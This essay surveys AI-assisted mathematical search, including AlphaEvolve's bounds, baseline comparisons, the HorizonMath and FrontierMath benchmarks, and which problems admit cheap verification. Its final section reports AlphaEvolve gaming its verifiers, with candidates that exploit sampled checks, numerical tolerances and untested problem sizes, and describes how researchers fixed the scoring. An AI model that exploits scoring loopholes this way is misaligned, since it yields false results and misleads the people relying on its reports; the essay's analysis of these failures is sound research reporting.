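If f is the distribution of a random number, f ∗ f is the distribution of the sum of two such numbers drawn independently. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2, an interval of length 1, so the average height of f ∗ f is 1 and its peak is at least 1. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that the peak is always at least C. The constant matters for the study of Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different.

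Any single f gives an upper bound on C. A constant function gives 2. The function f(x) = 1/√(2x + 1/2) gives π/2, or about 1.5708, because its autoconvolution stays at that value over half the interval and then falls. Researchers once conjectured that this was optimal.

To do better, they turned to step functions. For n steps of equal width with heights h₁, …, hₙ, the peak of f ∗ f, after scaling the area to 1, is

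2n × max over k of (sum of hᵢhⱼ with i + j = k) / (h₁ + … + hₙ)².

With two steps of heights 2 and 1, the three sums are 4, 4 and 1, so the score is 4 × 4/9, or about 1.78. This is better than the flat function's score, and ten steps are enough to get below π/2.

Before AlphaEvolve, the known bounds were 1.28 ≤ C ≤ 1.50992, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues give the upper bound as 1.50973. *Is AlphaEvolve problem B.1 hard?* reports that AlphaEvolve first improved the upper bound to 1.5053, using 600 steps. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5032 after the researchers told it about a Newton-like method from the earlier work for choosing how to change the steps' heights.

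Wang and colleagues then refined AlphaEvolve's function to get 1.50314, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues started from scratch and reached 1.50287 with 30,000 steps. The lowest bound so far appears to be 1.502745, from Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026). They used the same framework and model as Yuksekgonul and colleagues, but instead of training the model, they had it summarise what had worked in earlier attempts and included the relevant summaries in later prompts. A result at this level therefore did not require training the model.

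A lower bound is a claim about every possible f, so an example can't prove it. Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, used a different kind of search to raise the lower bound from 1.28 to 1.2937. They described functions by a finite list of quantities and wrote down conditions that every allowed f must satisfy. The smallest peak compatible with those conditions is a lower bound on C, and adding a valid condition can raise this bound but never lower it. One AI agent proposed conditions, and another checked the arguments for them and looked for counterexamples. People reviewed the remaining arguments, and a program certified the final number with rigorous bounds on rounding errors.

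C therefore lies between 1.2937 and 1.502745. AlphaEvolve and its successors have lowered the upper bound by about 0.007, and the two bounds are still about 0.21 apart.

The second autocorrelation inequality, a related problem, has since been settled by proof. It concerns how closely f ∗ f can resemble a flat block. The score is the integral of (f ∗ f)² divided by the product of the integral and the peak of f ∗ f, and it can't exceed 1. AlphaEvolve raised the best score from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in a quick experiment. Other researchers then reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods. In a later, longer run, AlphaEvolve found that such methods worked well and reached 0.961 with a very irregular function of 50,000 steps. Starting from that function, Kravatskiy and colleagues reached 0.96258 with a program that a person had edited.

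These scores did not show whether the true limit was below 1, as earlier researchers had tentatively conjectured. Crmarić, Kovač and Rupčić (2026), in *Sharpness of the Martin-O'Bryant autoconvolution inequality*, proved that the limit is exactly 1. They defined a sequence of step functions whose scores approach 1, but the number of steps grows so fast that the functions are hard to compute.

### Kakeya sets in finite fields

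Arithmetic modulo a prime p uses only the numbers 0 to p − 1 and drops multiples of p. Points with three such coordinates form a space of p³ points. A Kakeya set in this space contains a complete line in every direction, and the problem is to find the smallest such set. For p = 5, the space has 125 points and 31 directions, and each line has five points, so the lines in a small Kakeya set must overlap a great deal.

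Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes, so they used generalizer mode and scored each program by the average relative size of its sets over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a Kakeya set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 for p = 5. A short rule based on the squares modulo p generates the whole set. The best earlier construction had the same first two terms, plus a remainder of at most some constant times p, so the improvement was small.

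The evaluator had tested only finitely many primes, so the general claim still needed a proof. The researchers gave the program to Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, which derived the formula for the size and proved that the construction works. They compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for writing formal proofs, then turned the argument into a Lean proof.

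This sequence did not carry over to higher dimensions. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. The four-dimensional set was close to one in the literature, and after a simple change of variables, the two differed only inside a three-dimensional part of the space. The researchers had not explicitly given AlphaEvolve the paper with that construction, but its models may have been trained on it.

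In the related problem of Nikodym sets, every point must lie on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first three-dimensional construction was too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The researchers simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and found a construction that improved on the best one known.

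## What does the work: the search method, the formulation or the model

In nearly all of these results, people chose what counts as a candidate, wrote the scoring program and often supplied hints. The results also depended on the language model, the search procedure and a great deal of computing. A new record does not show which of these mattered most. To find out, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed.

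### Simple baselines against an evolutionary system

Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on nine problems where AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound. They budgeted $20 per problem for each method's use of Gemini 2.5 models. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system from Sakana AI. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles within 150 program evaluations.

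They compared it with two baselines. The first is independent sampling, with up to 2,000 programs per problem. The second is sequential sampling. The model writes 20 programs, then 20 more with three earlier programs and their scores in each prompt, and continues this way for ten rounds before starting afresh. The three programs are picked at random from those that ran without errors, regardless of score. ShinkaEvolve favours high scorers, and it ran for 500 to 800 generations on the same budget.

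| Problem | Best before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
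| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling five times and lost twice, and it beat sequential sampling three times and lost four times. Its more complex search method brought no clear advantage at this budget.

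These counts aren't a reliable way to rank the methods, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. The baselines also used only the strongest Gemini 2.5 model, while ShinkaEvolve mixed in cheaper ones. On the other hand, the researchers tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, and one of its developers helped with the runs.

AlphaEvolve improved on the earlier record on all nine problems, while ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each did so on four and independent sampling on two. But AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and probably much larger, and its users gave it more expert knowledge. Yuksekgonul and colleagues showed that independent sampling, with a larger budget and a different model, can beat AlphaEvolve's bound on Erdős's minimum overlap problem.

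The widest gap is on the kissing number in 11 dimensions, where none of the cheaper searches found an arrangement of more than 438 spheres, far fewer than in the construction mathematicians had before AlphaEvolve. Gideoni and colleagues note that the models often wrote out the spheres' positions directly instead of extending known constructions.

The scoring may have mattered too. Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and scored each arrangement by how much the spheres overlapped. A search can reduce the total overlap gradually, whereas a count of spheres gives it much less guidance.

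### Which parts of the search help

In *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used 40 optimisation problems from programming contests and allowed each method 600,000 tokens per problem, worth about four dollars. The best method was simple refinement, in which the model writes a program, revises it over a few turns using its test results, then starts again from scratch. It averaged 1,560 points, against 1,426 for independent sampling and 1,402 for their version of ShinkaEvolve.

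Refinement tested 54 programs per problem and ShinkaEvolve only 27, because ShinkaEvolve puts several programs from its archive into each prompt, so each new program takes more compute. Independent sampling tested 96 programs but never revised them. Feedback on a program therefore justified the extra compute, but a large archive did not. These were contest problems, and the same may not hold for mathematical bounds.

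Some evidence from mathematical problems suggests that the archive of programs helps. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes tests with a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, in which versions that drew on other programs in the archive for inspiration beat AlphaEvolve's result and versions that didn't draw on them did not. Google DeepMind also found in its own tests of AlphaEvolve that evolution contributed to the system's performance. *EvoX* (2026) describes a system that changes its search strategy during a run and matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven tasks. That comparison provides little evidence about the strategy, because AlphaEvolve's number of iterations is not public.

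In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve, on mathematical and contest problems. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The most common edits adjusted numerical constants, but edits that brought in an outside software library were the most likely to raise the score.

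Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their constants with a standard method, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one Heilbronn problem, tuning raised the score to 0.886, while the full run finished at 0.521. Much of what these systems did late in a run was therefore parameter tuning, which doesn't need a language model.

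### The formulation sets a ceiling

The uncertainty inequality shows why quite different searches can end in a tie. It concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. For even functions with f(0) and f̂(0) at most zero, the problem is to find the largest constant C such that

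A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C.

Any suitable f gives an upper bound on C. AlphaEvolve and the three cheaper methods all searched among functions of the form

f(x) = (α₀H₀ + α₁H₄ + α₂H₈ + α₃H₁₂) e^(−πx²),

where the H's are Hermite polynomials, a standard family, evaluated at √(2π)x. Each of these functions equals its own Fourier transform, so the bound is simply A(f)². The requirement that f(0) = 0 fixes one coefficient once the others are known, so a candidate consists of just three numbers. With so little to choose, the four searches had probably all found the best value that this family allows.

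Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve lowered the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. Search within the old formulation had lowered it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521, about a twentieth as much.

Even the new value was not a record. Georgiev and colleagues also ran AlphaEvolve with a different family of functions, built from Laguerre polynomials. Each candidate in this family is a list of points where the function touches zero without crossing it. Six points gave a bound of 0.32831, equal to an earlier human result, and twelve gave 0.3216. Mathematicians have announced a bound of 0.3102 in unpublished work. People chose all of these families, and that choice changed the bound much more than the choice of search method did.

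Gideoni and colleagues also tested narrower formulations. With only ten steps allowed on the minimum overlap problem, every method stopped at 0.3824, clearly worse than the usual 0.3809. With the radii of the 26 circles capped at 0.1, all three methods reportedly reached 2.514. But the hand-made grid obeys that cap and scores 2.5414. Either 2.514 is a misprint for 2.541, or all three methods missed an easy packing.

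A ceiling explains ties only if the methods reach it. On the kissing number and on sums and differences of sets, all three low-budget methods finished well below values already known to be possible. They needed a better search, more computing power or more knowledge of existing constructions, and a larger search space would not have helped.

A good formulation can make the language model unnecessary. In *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) wrote circle packing as equations and inequalities and gave it to two general-purpose optimisation programs, without writing a search method of their own. For 32 circles in a square, the programs found a sum of radii of 2.93957, beating AlphaEvolve's 2.93794.

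They did add one inequality that every valid packing already satisfies, a limit on the sum of the squared radii that follows from the square's area. Stating it helped the solvers find good packings. For packings of polygons, some other additions that looked equally sensible made the solvers perform worse, so even experts have to test which formulation works.

### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem includes expert advice. It gives the best known sum as 2.635, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues got the best known packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a plain description of the task.

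Six runs are very few. If the prompt made no difference and four of the six runs happened to succeed, those four would include all three expert-prompt runs one time in five. Still, the result casts doubt on comparisons in which each system has its own prompt, since a system may look efficient because its prompt contains part of the answer.

The same advice did not help the baselines. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to correct mistakes their own system tended to make.

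Independent sampling did better with a different kind of help, a function that computes the best radii for any given set of centres. The researchers gave it this function in an earlier version of the study, and it found the best known packing within 1,000 samples. Once the centres are fixed, the wall and overlap tests become linear inequalities in the radii, so standard software can find the best radii exactly. The model then only has to find good centres, which reduces the search from 78 numbers to 52.

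Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets in the plane over a finite field, a number system with only q elements, where q is the square of a prime. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q of the plane's q² points. The researchers then told it only that a set of about q² − q^(3/2) points was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a number of points proportional to q^(3/2), and eventually found sets that left out the full q^(3/2).

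For p = 101, q is 10,201, so q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million, while q log q is about 94,000. The hint included no construction, but it gave a target size, and because q^(3/2) equals p³, it may also have suggested constructions that use the smaller field of p elements. Mathematicians already knew that sets of this size existed, so this was a rediscovery. Nobody can give such a hint with certainty for an open problem.

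Georgiev and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it, and that insightful advice almost always improved the results. They credit their best results to combining human expertise with computing.

### The choice of model

Georgiev and colleagues also compared a strong model with a cheaper one on the first autocorrelation inequality. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls to reach similar results, but the strong model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. The cheapest way to beat the earlier record was therefore to run the cheap model many times, for a few dollars in total. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

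Runs with 20 parallel threads beat the earlier record much faster than runs with two, but used more model calls in total.

A model's skill at solving problems without search only partly predicts how useful it is in a search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models through the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning short routes between cities and packing items into bins. Models that gave better answers without search usually reached better final results, but some models with almost equal starting ability reached very different ones.

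The successful models made frequent small improvements and kept their proposals close to the good solutions they already had. Producing more unusual candidates did not by itself lead to better results. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for how often a model's proposals beat the programs it was revising, they could explain 37% of the variation in final scores, up from 20%. Part of that link is automatic, since a search that improves more often tends to finish with a higher score.

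Zhang and colleagues therefore also replaced some proposals from a model that refined solutions well with those of a model that had similar starting ability but improved on earlier solutions less often. On the route and bin-packing tasks, results got steadily worse as the share of replaced proposals grew. Georgiev and colleagues, by contrast, sometimes got better results by adding a cheap model to a strong one, perhaps because the cheap model added variety. Whether mixing helps may depend on how well the added model refines solutions. Zhang and colleagues used older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none of their tasks was an open mathematical problem.

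It is also useful to compare against a search with no language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) does this for codes that protect quantum computers from errors, using a genetic algorithm that randomly alters and recombines the same kind of candidate. On a measure of how much information the codes could hold, the genetic algorithm scored 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations, while the language model scored 704 after 213,000.

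But a code must also correct errors. On a measure that combines both qualities, the best verified code from the language model's search scored 12.0. A second genetic algorithm, run on two lattices where the language model had failed, found codes that scored at most 4.0. The first genetic algorithm received no feedback on error correction, while the language model's search received feedback on it that was often too optimistic. So the difference in quality may come partly from what each search was scored on, not only from the model's proposals.

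## Which problems have answers that can be checked cheaply

Packings, cap sets and step functions all answer questions of the form "Is there an object x with property R?" If a program can decide whether a given x has R, then one x with R proves that the answer is yes, no matter how it was found. Logicians write the claim as ∃x R(x) and call such an x a witness. A witness must be finite, so that a program can read it, and the check must be fast enough to run.

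### Four kinds of checkable question

In the simplest checkable problems, the goal is to show that an object exists. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, as the rows ++ and +− do. If the matrix has more than two rows, the number of rows must be a multiple of 4. The Hadamard conjecture is that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4.

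*Smallest unsolved instance of the Hadamard conjecture* records that mathematicians had Hadamard matrices for every multiple of 4 below 668. Raymond Paley's constructions cover orders q + 1 and 2(q + 1) for certain prime powers q, but order 668 would need q = 667 or q = 333, and neither is a prime power (667 = 23 × 29 and 333 = 9 × 37). To check a candidate of order 668, a program tests whether each of the 222,778 pairs of rows agrees in exactly half its positions. This means comparing about 149 million pairs of signs, which takes a laptop about a second. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a matrix that passes this check. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with two other people and Anthropic's model Claude, along with matrices for all the other unsolved orders up to 2000.

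Other questions have a record to beat. A difference triangle set is a table of whole numbers in which each row starts at 0 and increases, and no difference between two numbers in the same row occurs twice anywhere in the table. The single row 0, 1, 4, 6 works because its differences are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The aim is to make the largest number in the table as small as possible. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) includes the case of seven rows of six numbers in its benchmark, HorizonMath. The best published table goes up to 112, so a valid table whose largest number is 111 or less would set a record. Checking a table takes 105 subtractions and a search for repeats.

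A third kind of answer is a closed form, a finite expression in standard functions for a number that people can otherwise only approximate. One HorizonMath problem concerns an integral from a 2024 paper on spinors, with the value 1.77425…, for which the paper gave no closed form. GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from OpenAI, proposed

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The expression and the integral agree to 140 digits. Comparing digits can refute a formula but can't quite prove it. In this case, a short chain of standard identities also leads from the integral to the formula.

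A counterexample is a witness too, because one x without property P refutes the claim that every x has P. *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gives an example about voting. Suppose eight voters elect a committee of two. Three approve of candidates A and B, and five approve of C and D. Their share of the vote entitles the five to 1.25 seats, so they can block the committee of A and B by proposing C alone, because each of them approves of C and of nobody on the committee. No group can block the committee of A and C this way. In 2017 researchers asked whether there is an election in which every possible committee can be blocked by some group.

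A counterexample to the claim that every election has a committee nobody can block would be a list of ballots. Checking it means showing that every possible committee can be blocked. A program can do this in principle, but Epoch's may run out of time on a large election.

### Only one side is checkable

If no object has property R, no single example can show this, so it takes a proof about every object. In the committee question, Epoch had set the task of constructing an election in which every committee can be blocked by some group. Becker, Greger and Peters proved that the task was impossible because every election has a committee that no group can block. They credit the main idea and the proof to a long interactive session with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A program searching through elections would never have found an example, and its failure would not have explained why.

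The Riemann hypothesis has the same asymmetry. The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s for which the sum does not converge. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the critical line, where the real part of s is 1/2.

If someone proposed a zero off that line, a computer could confirm it by evaluating the function around the edge of a small rectangle that contains the proposed point and stays clear of the line. As s goes once around the edge, the function's value circles the origin as many times as there are zeros inside. This count is a whole number, so a calculation with strict limits on rounding error can determine it exactly. A count of one or more would disprove the hypothesis.

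But no calculation of this kind could have shown that the hypothesis is true. Computers had confirmed that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but infinitely many remained unchecked. Covering them all required a proof, which Alpöge found in November 2026 with internal Claude models, as Binder (2026) recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

Some statements can't be proved or refuted by exhibiting a finite object. One matrix settles the Hadamard conjecture for only one order, and even matrices for all orders up to 2000 would leave infinitely many orders open. Refuting the conjecture means showing that some order has no matrix, which again takes a proof or an impossibly long search.

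Statements about limits are similar. Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture concerned how fast the maximum number of pairs at distance exactly 1 grows as points are added to the plane. Any single finite set of points is consistent with the conjecture being either true or false. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count this among the AI results that mark a watershed for mathematical research. The disproof had to cover arbitrarily large sets of points, so it too required a proof.

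A finite object can still bound a limit when a theorem connects the two. For example, a single cap set of 112 points in six dimensions gives a lower bound on the growth constant c. Joining the coordinates of any two of its points gives a point in twelve dimensions, and the 112² points formed this way are again a cap set. Repeating the step gives ever larger cap sets, so c is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.195.

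Epoch AI's *Degree vs. Sensitivity for Boolean Functions* describes an open problem that works the same way. The goal is to find a polynomial that equals 0 or 1 whenever each input is 0 or 1. When every input is 0, the number of inputs that would each change the result if switched to 1 on its own must be larger than the polynomial's degree raised to the power log 6 / log 3 (about 1.63). Substituting such a polynomial into itself repeatedly would give arbitrarily large examples with the same exponent.

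As with the 26 circles, a construction can improve only one of the two bounds on a quantity. In the difference triangle set, seven rows with 15 differences each give 105 different positive integers, so the largest must be at least 105. A better table could lower the upper bound of 112 but not raise the lower bound of 105.

A construction sometimes settles a question by matching a bound that has already been proved. One example is the question of how much faster the number of pairwise sums of a finite set of whole numbers can grow than the number of pairwise differences. A 1969 theorem capped the exponent that measures this at 2, but for more than 50 years the best constructions barely exceeded 1.1. In July 2026 the Chinese company Tencent announced an explicit construction, found with the help of its research agent Hyra, that raised the lower bound to 2. Together with the 1969 theorem, it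 shows that the best exponent is exactly 2.

People can also prove a theorem that makes the harder side checkable, as Kim and Pilanci did for the first autocorrelation inequality. Another example is the Ramsey number R(k, k), the smallest number of people that guarantees k mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers among them. Before HorizonMath, the upper bound for large k was cᵏ, with c about 3.7992. Mathematicians' earlier proofs provide a template that turns a suitable set of choices into a valid bound for all large k, so improving the bound only requires finding better choices. GPT-5.4 Pro lowered c in this way.

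### What makes a search practical

A question of this form guarantees only that a program could recognise a right answer. To find one, a search needs several other things.

The check has to be fast and should preferably be exact. One processor can check 86,400 candidates a day if each check takes a second, but only 24 if each takes an hour. The Hadamard check is exact because it uses only whole numbers, so it needs no tolerance for rounding error.

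A search also benefits from a score that gives partial credit to failed candidates. For a table of signs, one can take each pair of rows, subtract the number of disagreements from the number of agreements, square the result, and add up these squares. The total is zero only for a Hadamard matrix, and it falls as the pairs of rows get closer to having equal numbers of agreements and disagreements. But a table with a very low total may still be many changes away from any Hadamard matrix.

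Georgiev and colleagues report this dependence for AlphaEvolve. They write that it excels when the problem is to optimise a smooth score that a search can improve step by step, but that "it sometimes struggles otherwise". In several cases it did not come close to the best known result. They did not compare smooth and rough scores for the same problem, so their claim about smoothness is a judgement from experience.

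Small objects are easier to find. A table of order 668 has 446,224 signs, which allows about 10¹³⁴⁰⁰⁰ tables. Mathematicians often shrink such a search by assuming a structure. One standard design uses four blocks of 167 by 167 signs, and in each block every row is the previous row shifted by one place. The first rows of the four blocks determine the whole table, so only 668 signs remain to be chosen, with about 10²⁰¹ possibilities. That is still far too many to enumerate, and the search will fail if no valid table has this structure. A witness may also be too large to check. In September 2026 Epoch AI removed a problem from its benchmark because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

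Related problems help too, because a method that works on one can be tried on the next. Georgiev and colleagues found AlphaEvolve most effective on large collections of loosely related problems, such as packings. The inverse Galois problem, which concerns the kinds of symmetry that the roots of a polynomial with rational coefficients can have, also offers many related cases. Chiou reports in *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem* that amateurs and mathematicians raced to find all 25,000 cases of one version.

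Finally, a solution has to exist. A Latin square of order 10 is a 10 by 10 table in which every digit appears once in each row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces each of the 100 possible pairs of digits once. Nobody knows whether there are three Latin squares of order 10 that are all orthogonal to one another. A program could check a proposed trio almost instantly. But if no such trio exists, every search will fail, and we won't be able to tell from the failures alone whether the searches were just unlucky.

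### HorizonMath

HorizonMath collects 113 checkable problems from eight fields of mathematics and physics. AI agents with web search compiled a long list from the research literature, and human experts narrowed it down. Ten of the problems have known solutions and are used for calibration. HorizonMath sorts the other 103, which are unsolved, into three levels of estimated difficulty.

A model answers each problem with a Python function that returns an expression or an object. The check depends on the type of problem:

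| Type of problem | What counts as a solution |
|---|---|
| Closed form | an expression that matches the reference value, normally to 20 digits |
| Better bound | a valid object that strictly beats the published record |
| Existence | an object that meets every stated condition |

More than half of the problems ask for closed forms. Their prompts give at most five significant figures of the number, which discourages fitting an expression to the digits. A language model also screens answers for forbidden operations, but it makes some mistakes.

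Wang, Motwani and colleagues tested nine models or model settings, mostly with one attempt per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol did best at its highest setting, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5%), of which seven were calibration problems and six were previously unsolved. All the others scored under 10%. A model that solved every calibration problem and nothing else would score 8.8%, so a score below 10% is about what to expect from a strong model that found nothing new. The test predates the GPT-6 models.

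GPT-5.4 Pro found three of the six new results, and GPT-5.6 Sol found all six. Experts verified every one. Four are closed forms and two are better bounds, so no model produced an object whose existence had been in doubt. These results are weak evidence about which type of problem is easiest, because there are so few of them and the collection contains so many closed forms.

One of the two improved bounds concerns the Kakeya needle problem with 128 thin triangles. Without overlap, the triangles would cover an area of 0.5. Keich's construction reduces this to about 0.11921, and AlphaEvolve had reduced it further to 0.11481. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 0.10915, almost 5% smaller than AlphaEvolve's result.

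The model wrote a program to find the 128 positions. The program has 127 adjustable numbers, each of which shifts a run of between one and 64 neighbouring triangles together. It makes rough improvements to five starting patterns and picks the best result, then adjusts the 127 numbers one at a time, keeping each change that reduces the area. This is ordinary local search with a well-chosen set of moves. HorizonMath was meant to contain problems that resist numerical optimisation, but here a better description of the candidates was enough to make such optimisation work. The model chose that description itself, unlike in most of the AlphaEvolve experiments.

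### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI built its benchmark more selectively. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three mathematicians reviewed them. The minimum standard in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* is that someone posed the problem at least ten years ago and at least two independent teams have worked on it. Each problem comes with its own checking program. In July 2026 Epoch expanded the collection to 50 problems and removed two others because their checking programs were not reliable enough.

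Epoch gives each model it tests four attempts per problem, with up to a million tokens of output per attempt and access to programming tools and web search. It doesn't publish percentage scores, because it retires problems once someone solves them. A percentage would also be hard to interpret, because Epoch estimates from rough guesses about each problem that 5 to 20 of the 50 (10% to 40%) have no solution of the required form. It left out problems where mathematicians agree that no solution exists, such as finding a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, but kept those where opinion is divided, including one that amounts to disproving the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

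The first FrontierMath problem that AI solved came from Will Brian. It was a conjecture he and Paul Larson had stated in 2019 about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication. Epoch later removed the problem, judging in hindsight that it was not notable enough.

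Two better-known problems were solved in August 2026. One was to find a polynomial with rational coefficients whose roots have the symmetries of the Mathieu group M23, which has 10,200,960 elements. Huang and colleagues solved it with the help of AI. Epoch at first credited the solution to humans because the researchers could not clearly separate their contributions from the AI's. One of them said it was "practically impossible to draw a sharp line". The other problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which Epoch provisionally marked as solved by AI.

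In September Epoch added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI, but that AI did not solve on its own. It relabelled several earlier solutions, and the committee problem now has this label. Peters told Epoch that a simple prompt does not seem to be enough for Astra to solve it. Other problems remain open. Epoch AI's *Littlewood Polynomials with Large Normalized Mahler Measure* describes one, which is to find polynomials whose coefficients are all 1 or −1 and whose average size on the unit circle is, in a certain sense, large.

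These solutions show that AI can help answer questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. They are weaker evidence of AI's ability in mathematics as a whole, because the benchmark leans towards combinatorics and number theory and excludes many important questions. Epoch itself suggests that AI may be "especially well-suited to this sort of verifiable problem".

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that the "vast majority" of open problems have no generator-verifier gap, because they call for a proof of a general statement. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) makes the same point. Neither paper gives a count, although Bloom runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems and has seen a great many of them. A large batch of results that OpenAI released in October 2026 gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of its 372 results, 78 (21%) are counterexamples and most prove or disprove general statements,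 according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

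## What a check certifies and what it misses

Even when a problem suits automatic checking, someone has to write the checking code, and a search maximises whatever score that code gives. If the code does not match the intended problem, candidates that exploit the mismatch can outscore genuine solutions because they avoid a constraint that genuine solutions must meet. The earlier calculation of false acceptances assumed that a fixed share of wrong candidates pass, but a search that builds on its high-scoring candidates raises that share once it finds a loophole.

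### Loopholes in scoring code

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve. One cause was that the verifier tested only a sample of points when a condition, such as a function being positive, had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a verifier checks that a function is positive at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all 101 points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes although it is negative on half the interval. A random guess would rarely pass this way, but a search will tend to move towards such functions if negative values raise the score.

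The functions that exploited numerical integration in the researchers' first problem also scored well without being good solutions. If they tried that problem again, they would allow only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves between consecutive multiples of the step width. Its minimum therefore occurs at one of those multiples or at an end of the range, and can be computed exactly with a finite sum.

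A verifier may also test only some sizes of a problem. One task from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n by n grid except for exactly one square in each row and column. The researchers scored programs only when n was a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave optimal tilings for those sizes, but one of them gave uneven results at other sizes.

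A verifier that allows a numerical tolerance can also accept false solutions. Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the researchers who tried AlphaEvolve on this problem, wrote on his blog in November 2025 that their first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the verifier counted their distances from another vertex as equal.

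An example with eight points shows why this works. Four lie very close together on a circle, and the other four lie equally close together on the opposite side. The polygon is convex, and the distances from any vertex to the four points opposite differ by less than the width of a group. If that width is 10⁻¹² and the tolerance is 10⁻⁹, the verifier reports a counterexample, although the question is still open.

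Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by scaling each polygon to a diameter of 1 and dividing the error in the distances by the square of the shortest side. Placing two neighbouring vertices within 10⁻¹² of each other now multiplies the error by at least 10²⁴. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at equal distance from it, as mathematicians had before, but none in which every vertex has four.

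They added similar safeguards to other geometric problems. In one, they rejected any set with two points too close together or three points almost in a line. In another, where the goal is to find infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, because nearly parallel cylinders could pass the check through numerical errors. With these rules, the verifier would also reject a true solution that had a very short side or a very distant contact.

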